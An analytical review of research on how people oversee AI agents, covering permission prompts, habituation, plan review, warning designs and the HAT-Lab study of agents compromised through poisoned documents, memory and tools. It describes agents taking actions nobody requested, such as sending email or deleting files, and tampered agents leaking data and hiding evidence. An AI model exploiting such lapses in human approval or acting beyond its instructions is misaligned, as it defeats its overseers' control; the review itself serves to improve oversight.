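People may also grant agents more latitude because agents have become more reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff trusted the agent more because it had improved, the extra latitude reflected better-informed trust rather than carelessness. This evidence is limited, because Anthropic's employees know its models unusually well and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

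The other favourable interpretation is that people now monitor agents instead of approving their actions. The reasons people interrupt only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude also classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of these categories is specifically for stopping harmful actions, although some of the corrections may have done so.

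In interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They preferred to divide work into small tasks and check the results, though they often took shortcuts in checking, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when people mostly gave agents short jobs, so these habits may have changed since.

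In the more recent survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of the 107 practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. At least ten must have chosen both answers. The two are compatible because a developer may watch an agent closely while it changes a payment system and ignore it while it writes tests.

Agents also limit their own latitude by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. A user who leaves such an agent running may be relying on it to ask when it is unsure, which works less well if the agent is confidently wrong.

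### What developers consider before granting permission

Developers in the same survey said that trust mattered, but more of them cited limits on the damage an agent could do. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to let it make changes, and over 80% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment or when the agent's access had clear limits. By comparison, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably.

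A person who gives an agent latitude because it can do little harm may trust the sandbox more than the agent. For example, someone might let a mail agent sort ten thousand archived newsletters unsupervised because nothing important could happen to them.

Wu and colleagues found a similar preference when they asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Most wanted agents to be more reliable, but more than half of the responses also included requests for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of their actions, or a way to undo them.

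They also found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of development work. The differences between developers could reflect how trusting they are in general, but also their employers' rules, working environments or tolerance for risk. Developers may have little reason to treat writing code and writing tests differently, because both mostly produce changes they can inspect and reverse. Autonomy might vary more between tasks in everyday work, which includes irreversible actions.

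### Sending an email without asking

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. It could read and write files, run commands and send email from a test account. After each task, the students rated the result, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on scales from 1 to 5:

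| Task | Success | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers had rated the stakes as moderate for the email and high for the assignment, where a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file. Yet students trusted the agent significantly less with the email and had a much stronger preference for it to ask first. A sent email can't be taken back, and another person sees it. The assignment check only produced advice, which the student could verify before submitting.

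So high stakes alone don't make people withhold latitude. As Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether irreversibility or visibility to others matters more, since the email had both and also differed in other ways. The lower trust may simply reflect poor quality, because students rated the email as the least successful result. Poor quality is less likely to explain the strong preference for being asked, since all 20 students specifically objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or confirmation.

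Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had not acted without explicit permission. For example, an agent might send a client a well-written message with the right price when the user wanted to decide whether to send it.

The term "boundary of permission" suggests a clearer line than there was, because the task was to write and send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the message. Regret also followed a harmless action, when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

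Fifteen of the 20 students wanted a better preview of actions, the most frequently requested remedy. But they made this request after a single email, and someone who sends 60 a day might soon find previews as tiresome as other prompts. The experiment also didn't test whether regret leads people to reduce an agent's latitude later.

Anthropic classified 0.8% of its customers' tool calls as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is still 8,000 in every million calls. An agent that could recognise these actions and asked for approval only before taking them would interrupt its user far less often than one that asked before every action.

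### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks from work and everyday life. Each person rated how much of nine of these tasks they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), if it could do the whole task. Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%.

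Trust had the strongest association with these preferences. When people trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale, they wanted about half a point more automation, after adjustment for factors such as expected savings and previous use of AI for the task. Privacy concerns made no difference after adjustment for the other factors. The trust result is the most direct support here for the claim that people who trust agents more give them more latitude. But the same people rated both trust and automation, so general enthusiasm for AI could have raised both ratings, and the agent was imaginary, so nobody had to give it access to anything.

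Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while people stay involved or keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person. The question asked how the AI should perform the task and didn't mention approval, so some participants may have assumed the AI would ask for it.

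These answers seem to conflict with the practitioners' survey, in which 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The wording probably explains some of the difference, because Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task people wanted help with, which doesn't draw attention to what the agent would need to read.

Stated preferences look stricter than the settings people use. In the practitioners' survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files and 23.4% said they never would, yet 22.2% of the settings files that UpGuard collected allowed deletion without asking. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but hardly any of the settings files had a rule forbidding it. The survey and the settings files came from different groups of people, and a developer can also protect data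 by refusing a request or keeping the data on another machine. But if only the user enforces a limit, the user has to notice each time the agent is about to cross it.

People also face a different choice in a survey than at work. In a survey, they see deletion named and can answer "never" without consequence. At work, they may see a prompt to run a Python script, which looks routine but can delete files, and refusing it stops the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could make rules in advance set most of them to "ask", so they kept the decisions for themselves but would have to answer a prompt every time.

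## Whether people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them

Users who don't want to set permissions in advance can have the agent ask before it acts, but this protects them only if they refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tested whether people refuse them with coding agents, agents that use websites and simulated everyday assistants. In nearly all of these experiments, participants had nothing of their own at risk.

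### One dangerous command

The largest test is a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

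Only 143 testers (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The testers may have been paying some attention to what they approved. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, but if the rate was similar, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one.

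### Approval rates in ordinary use

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93% and said that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts are for routine commands that a careful reader would approve too.

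Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but few of the reasons to reject a plan have to do with safety. The plan might leave out a feature or use a method the user dislikes, and sending it back is a normal way to improve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that some products let users attach comments when they review a plan. Users have much less to form an opinion about when they are asked to approve a single command. For example, someone might rewrite a mail agent's plan for the week and then approve forty individual deletions without reading them.

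Some evidence suggests that harmful actions get past manual approval in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with an automated reviewer. An AI model graded the harm. Users also choose how actions are approved, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

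### Why so many testers approved

Approving the dangerous command was an error of commission, made even though the evidence against it was in the prompt itself, which is consistent with automation bias. But the study had no comparison group, such as testers who found the same command in a colleague's written instructions, so it can't show that people were less careful because the request came from an AI.

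Low stakes are another possible cause. Under the checking rule, reading a prompt is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage to justify the effort. Suppose a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour takes five seconds to read a prompt properly, which costs about 8 cents. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and reading catches half of the dangerous ones, reading every prompt is worthwhile only when a dangerous command does more than about $1,700 of damage on average. Wiping a production database would cost far more, but the testers had no production database at risk. However, they were professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

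The rarity of harmful actions probably mattered too, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, which are among those where oversight matters most.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits both a change in expectations and habituation, which means responding less to something simply because it keeps recurring. An experimenter could separate the two by changing how the prompts look partway through, which should restore attention lost to habituation but gives people no reason to expect more danger. The fall might also reflect who the testers were. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

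Whatever caused the fall explains only a small part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Repetition within the session therefore can't have been the main reason, though some testers may have brought the habit from other software.

The study also provides no evidence on the effects of source credibility or humanlike cues, because it varied neither. It did not examine whether refusals were related to how much each tester trusted the agent.

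Anthropic used these results, like its figures on standing permissions, to argue for automated review. Willison reports that before the results came out, the company's Cat Wu had said that with such a system the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic's interest in automated review is a reason to want an independent study of developers working on their own code, though it doesn't make the 13.6% figure wrong.

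### Habituation in code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a study of habituation over months. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

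The change within individuals was smaller. The average approval rate rose by about six percentage points between the first and second half of each person's reviews. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned from good experience that the code deserved more trust, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or they stopped inspecting the code closely. They favour the last because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones, probably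 more because of a longer queue than slower reading.

Unlike the 1,053 testers, these reviewers were working on real projects. They approved more and wrote less, but the data do not show that they missed more faults.

### What the prompt shows

Some harmful requests look harmless even to an attentive reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the filename is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with the raw invoice data.

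To test how much the prompt matters, the researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers act as reviewers. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
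| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The best prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half while approvals of harmless requests fell only slightly, so people mostly got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from having more information. Organising the facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by about eight percentage points, but with 20 people per group the results are also consistent with no effect (95% credible interval from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more).

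Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, although many of the violations were harder to see. Reviewing was the participants' only job, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. This suggests that the testers missed unsafe requests mainly because they weren't paying enough attention, not because they couldn't recognise danger, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

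At 33 seconds per decision, however, a developer who received 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes answering them. Detailed prompts therefore make more sense for a few consequential actions than for everything an agent does.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In the experiments so far, the harmful request came from the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied harm that starts with a website. The study used 16 shopping, video and social media tasks, each with one manipulative design, such as a ticked box that shares personal data or a false claim that stock is running out. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent at work. They could pause it, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement.

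In ten of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. In two they were more likely to, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way. The researchers report an improvement in 14 tasks, but these counts come from their own figures. Across all the tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time on average when working alone and 85% when supervising. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the results for single tasks are rough.

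People seemed to notice less manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they did the task themselves. They reported seeing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. The difference could be due to chance, but the interviews support it. Several people said they had looked only at the product or tab the agent chose. One said that after the agent picked an item, "I did not even see other ones."

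Both results can be true because people can avoid a manipulation without noticing it. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping counted as avoidance even if the participant had not noticed the manipulation.

Much of this success probably came from the agent itself. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. A supervisor who approved everything would therefore have done well on most tasks. The experiment compared supervised agents with people working alone, so it can't show how much better supervised agents did than the agent would have done alone.

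The five tasks in which Operator asked for confirmation are a better test of human judgement. People avoided the manipulation in these tasks 54% of the time when supervising and 33% of the time when alone. They did better with a ticked box or a confusingly worded question, but only a quarter of supervisors avoided registering for an account they didn't need. Some regarded registration as normal, so they saw no reason to object when Operator paused.

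Watching the agent also didn't make it easy to understand. Eight participants described switching between its written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 said they had to guess why it did what it did. Someone watching their mail agent click through a supplier's website could likewise spend so much effort following the agent that they miss an extra charge on the page.

### Reviewing the plan

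Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but that doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Three of the assistant's initial plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action the assistant proposed, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

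Most people trusted the flawed plans. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, participants distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the correct ones. This is partly because a flawed plan doesn't always fail. At least one step in the plan for paying a credit card bill didn't match the action the task required, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without human involvement.

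Editing helped with one bad plan but harmed some good ones, and on average it made plans slightly worse. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. None of the people who couldn't edit the plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But in a simple alarm-setting task with a correct plan, the share of right results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not change individual actions.

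The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the right result 6% of the time on its own and 23% of the time when people could review each action.

He et al. conclude that involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but the evidence is thin. The agent got the right result in 54% of tasks on its own, 53% when people reviewed only the actions, 47% when they edited only the plan, and 56% when they did both. Reviewing actions clearly helped only in the trip task, and that analysis left out the plans people had made worse. Involvement also increased mental workload and lowered confidence.

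Checking at a few points during a task is a compromise between approving every action and reviewing only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred it to a single final check. It also took less time overall, especially when the agent went wrong early, because people could correct a mistake before the agent built on it. Another disadvantage of leaving everything to a final review is that people can miss small errors with large effects, as they did when reading a detailed record of an agent's steps in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). A better display may not fix this. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

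### Rules in advance and questions about exceptions

Rules set in advance could spare people from making decisions when they are tired or busy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with two alternatives. 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

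One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approving every action | Consulted on exceptions | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
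| Excessive actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Excessive actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of excessive behaviour they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when people were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group, which weakened the random assignment, but the results were similar without them. The difference between the rules and the model that consulted people was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

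The main reason is that people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Choosing "never" for private data would have blocked two excessive actions without stopping anything the task needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People set the rule before seeing the day's tasks, so they couldn't have known that "never" would block nothing they needed.

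It is less clear why people in this group approved more of what they saw. Wary people could choose "never", which would leave more lenient people to answer the prompts. That might explain the higher approval rate, but not why more excessive actions went ahead overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. Yan's experiment can't test this, though people in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

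Some approvals may have been reasonable. Between 84% and 100% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would find helpful even if they hadn't requested it. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. That is harder to defend, although the timesheet didn't belong to any of them.

The group asked about only the actions that a model flagged provides the clearest test of whether fewer, better-chosen questions make people more vigilant. The model flagged all seven excessive actions and only three others, so 70% of the prompts deserved a refusal, compared with 39% when people had to approve every action. Yet people refused no more often. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions in every group, so they didn't show that a model had flagged these actions as questionable. In the experiment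 by Hossain and colleagues, people refused much more often when they could see the user's instructions and the earlier steps, so a flagged action would probably get more scrutiny if the prompt explained why it was flagged.

An automated reviewer can block harmful actions without relying on a person to notice them. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89% of the commands in the tester study, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. But it missed 17% of a small set of dangerous actions that had occurred in real work, and Anthropic says it is no substitute for careful human review of critical systems.

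## Whether users notice that an agent has been compromised

A permission prompt helps only if it shows the harmful action. A compromised agent may instead deliver work that looks finished, such as a ranking of job candidates that an outsider has rigged, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. One large experiment tested whether users do, with agents performing simulated office and everyday tasks. The other evidence comes from studies of agents that draft messages or use websites, and from surveys and interviews with AI users.

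### Sensing, identifying and acting

To stop a compromised agent, a user has to notice that something is wrong, identify what it is, and act on it. Suppose an outsider has tampered with a mail agent so that it recommends an expensive supplier. The user may notice that the price looks odd. If they assume it is an arithmetic mistake, they will correct the figure and keep using the agent, and the outsider will still influence the next recommendation. Only a user who suspects tampering has a reason to disconnect the agent.

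People can also stop an agent without sensing that anything is wrong, as some supervisors did in Tang and colleagues' study of manipulative websites. People working alone in that study did better when the result was clearly not what they wanted. When a website slipped an extra item into the shopping basket, 70% of them noticed and removed it. Someone who asks an agent to find the best job candidate has no such warning, because they don't know the right answer beforehand.

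### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI frequently or every day. Each person used an agent on the HAT-Lab platform to do three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email or comparing taxi fares. The researchers had tampered with the agent in every task. They corrupted the documents or web pages it read in five tasks, its memory in three, and a tool in one. The effects included a rigged ranking, an exaggerated medical score and private details sent to the wrong person.

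Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning:

- a notice shown once at the start
- a constant reminder, with an icon and a short warning beside every response
- an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and that the participant had to acknowledge before continuing.

In a questionnaire about each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed "unusual or questionable". They counted "yes" and "unsure" as sensing a risk, and a correct description of the tampering as identifying it. They have no comparable measure of whether participants acted on the risk, such as how many rejected the agent's work.

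Participants sensed something wrong 8.6% of the time with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They correctly identified the tampering 2.7% of the time with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of the people who got the one-time notice noticed it, so this group's results show roughly what happens without a warning.

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI at least moderately to complete tasks accurately, and 75.9% said they often or always double-checked its output. About 75% were very or extremely confident that they could spot problems. Li and colleagues call this an "illusion of preparedness". But when they asked about confidence, they gave "errors or unexpected behavior" as examples of problems, and participants may well be good at spotting those. Someone who reliably catches made-up facts could still miss the effect of an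 instruction hidden in a CV.

### What the percentages count

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it fits a share of tasks. Their results tables list 183 people with the one-time notice, 60 with the reminder and 60 with the alert. At three tasks each, that makes 549, 180 and 180 tasks, and the published percentages match whole numbers of them:

- one-time notice: 47 / 549 = 8.6%
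- reminder: 36 / 180 = 20.0%
- alert: 45 / 180 = 25.0%
- all tasks: 128 / 909 = 14.1%, the overall rate in the paper.

These counts are a reconstruction, since the paper gives only percentages.

The result is less bleak when counted by person. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) sensed something in at least one task. In the group with the one-time notice, the 47 reports must have come from between 16 and 47 people, or 9% to 26% of the group. Still, participants sensed nothing in 781 of the 909 tasks.

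By the same reconstruction, people with the one-time notice correctly identified the tampering in 15 tasks, about a third of those in which they sensed something wrong. People with the alert identified it in 31, more than two-thirds. The difference matters because an owner who only senses that something is wrong doesn't know whether to fix one email or disconnect the agent.

The experiment included no untampered tasks, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate, which signal detection analysis requires. The reminder may have led more people to answer "unsure" without making them better at telling tampered work from sound work, and some people may have thought the alert itself was the unusual thing. The rise in correct descriptions is stronger evidence that the alert helped, although the alert also directed people to the suspicious output. If a vendor's software could recognise tampered output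 that reliably, the vendor could block it instead of alerting users.

It is also unclear how much participants suspected. The sample questionnaire follows its items about unusual output with one that says someone manipulated the agent's work and asks how serious that is. If participants filled in each questionnaire before starting the next task, they knew during the second and third tasks that tampering was possible. The low rates would then be more worrying, because real users get no such hint. Comparing first tasks with third tasks would show whether the hint helped, but Li and colleagues don't report results by task order.

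The paper is also inconsistent about group sizes. According to the text, random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the tables and percentages fit groups of 183, 60 and 60. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups that uneven. If the researchers assigned people in some other way, the groups may have differed in more than the warnings they saw.

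### Which warnings helped

If the groups are comparable, both the reminder and the alert clearly led to more reports than the one-time notice. The evidence that a warning has to interrupt people is weaker. The alert led to 45 reports in 180 tasks and the reminder to 36, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.26).

The benefit also varied by task:

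| Task | Sensed something, one-time notice | Sensed something, alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A person can check a letter by reading it, but checking the email task would mean tracing what the agent had sent and to whom. This fits the checking rule, under which an alert is of little use to someone who can't easily find the fault. But each percentage for the alert is consistent with a group of only 20 people (eight, ten, three and three of them), and Li and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the results.

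In the email task, the compromised agent also deleted the evidence. By the standard of Jovchevski and colleagues, failing to notice isn't automation bias if the person had no practical access to contrary evidence. The result is better evidence of the limits of asking people to watch an agent than of any bias in the people watching.

Warnings could also raise trust. Li and colleagues found that participants who missed the tampering often reported trusting AI more after the experiment, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This reaction is reasonable, since a system that flags suspicious output is safer than one that doesn't, provided it flags the right things. But people may assume that anything unflagged is safe. For example, an inbox owner whose agent has flagged two strange messages may trust a third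 because it wasn't flagged.

Some of the extra trust may have come from having a pleasant session with a helpful agent, regardless of the warning. Among people who got the alert, those who missed the tampering rated the pleasantness of the experience 4.59 out of 5, while those who sensed something was wrong rated it 3.96. An experiment with untampered agents and no warnings would show how much trust rises just from using an agent.

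### The "expert's paradox"

Li and colleagues report that professionals with IT or coding expertise noticed less than other participants, and call this the "expert's paradox". In their explanation, experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and take for granted that the process behind it is sound. The reconstructed counts are:

| Warning | IT professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
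| One-time notice | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 tasks (9.6%) |
| Reminder | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

To test the first row, assume that both groups notice at the same underlying rate, estimated as 47 / 549 = 0.0856. The standard error of the difference between them is then

√[0.0856 × 0.9144 × (1/207 + 1/342)] ≈ 0.0246

and the observed difference, in standard errors, is

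z = (0.0965 − 0.0676) / 0.0246 ≈ 1.17

This gives p ≈ 0.24, so a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in four even if expertise made no difference. Combining all three rows gives p ≈ 0.17. Both calculations treat every task as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence is probably even weaker.

The two groups also did different tasks. Li and colleagues reserved a medical task and two coding tasks for people with relevant backgrounds, and professionals could have scored lower simply because tampering was harder to spot in those tasks. Comparing the groups within each coding task avoids this problem, and the professionals still did worse, with 0.0% against 8.1% in one task and 9.1% against 13.5% in the other. But 8.1% and 13.5% would be consistent with three and five people out of 37, so the larger gap may come from only three people.

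The data count against the idea that technical people will catch a compromised agent. With the one-time notice, the 95% confidence interval for the professionals' rate runs from about 7.5 percentage points below the other participants' rate to about 1.8 points above it, so any advantage they had must have been small. This isn't surprising for most of these tasks, since software engineers have no special knowledge of taxi fares or cover letters.

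### Six patterns of failure

Li and colleagues used participants' comments to describe six ways of thinking that left people open to deception:

- **Task-focused tunnelling:** concentrating so hard on the job that nothing is left for security.
- **Partial verification:** checking the first few results and trusting the rest if those look right.
- **Utility override:** accepting a known risk because the agent is so useful.
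- **Transparency preference:** taking a warning as a sign that the system is well made.
- **Algorithmic adherence:** assuming that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- **Vigilance degradation:** growing less careful after good experiences.

They argue that these patterns reinforce each other, because usefulness leads to lighter checking, which leads to complete deference. The comments make each pattern believable. One student admitted that they "only checked the first few things". But the paper doesn't say how common each pattern was, or show that individuals moved through them in that order. People who noticed the tampering may also have checked only the first few things and found it by luck.

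Li and colleagues cite automation bias, source credibility and anthropomorphism to explain why people trust agents, but their experiment varied none of them. Every participant worked with an agent, and no group had a more expert or more humanlike one. The low rates of noticing therefore can't show which of the three, if any, was responsible.

People also miss tampering when no agent is involved. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 39 people did tasks themselves on websites that researchers had altered. Although they were told to avoid privacy violations, 38 accepted a long privacy policy with a harmful instruction buried in it. Hardly anyone reads such documents. Afterwards, participants were as willing as before to delegate such tasks to an AI agent, which is to be expected since they hadn't noticed the danger.

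To test the common account fairly, researchers would give some people a tampered report from an agent and others the same report from a human assistant. Comparing agent users with people who do the job by hand wouldn't be a fair test, because much of the tampering in HAT-Lab affected only the agent. A recruiter reading a CV on paper can't be influenced by text that only software can read, so in such cases using the agent creates the danger, whatever the user thinks of it.

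### Does low trust help people notice?

In HAT-Lab, people who reported low trust in the agent's work on a task sensed something wrong 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for everyone else. This seems to support the common view that people who trust an agent more are less likely to notice when it does something wrong. But participants rated their trust after doing the task, so noticing a problem may have lowered their trust.

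Trust measured before the experiment is a better test because the tampering can't have affected it. In the same analysis, it made almost no difference, with rates of 8.2% for people with lower trust and 8.3% for people with higher trust. But another table shows that the 85 people who sensed something at least once had started with slightly lower trust than the rest (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). Li and colleagues don't reconcile the two results. The first analysis counts tasks, and its overall rate of about 8% suggests that it mostly covers people with the one-time notice, while the second counts people from all three groups. Prior trust may therefore matter a little, but much less than the ratings given after the tasks suggest.

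The paper's statistics should also be read with care. The p-value for the comparison of prior trust by person is 0.021 in the text but 0.007 in the table. The paper reports p = 0.16 for a comparison of 8.35% with 8.15%, but the stated test would give a value close to 1.

Li and colleagues also credit a "security mindset" with helping users notice. People who said they relied mainly on their own judgement sensed something wrong in 19.6% of tasks. Li and colleagues compare this with the overall rate of 14.1%, which includes those same people. The rate for everyone else works out at about 10.8%, so the gap is wider than their comparison suggests. But the question about what people relied on also came after the task, and those who had spotted a problem would have been more likely to say they relied on their own judgement.

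### Private details in an agent's draft

To find out whether noticing lowers trust, researchers need to measure trust before and after. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) did this in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, a study of agents that draft messages. Nobody had tampered with these agents, but their drafts disclosed private information. One draft to a friend about a job revealed another candidate's traumatic experience.

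The 300 participants first wrote their own message, using fictional information. They then saw the agent's draft and said whether they preferred it, preferred their own or liked both. The researchers pointed out the sensitive details only afterwards, and asked how harmful it would be to share them. On average, participants' own messages disclosed 15.7% of the details they rated as harmful. If everyone had sent the draft they preferred, this would have risen to 38.4%, or to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent the agent's.

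Only 85 people (28.3%) rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. About 70 others preferred their own draft for reasons such as tone, so they would have protected the private details by accident. Although 63.7% of participants said they preferred to review an agent's messages before it sent them, fewer than half as many caught the leak in the message they reviewed.

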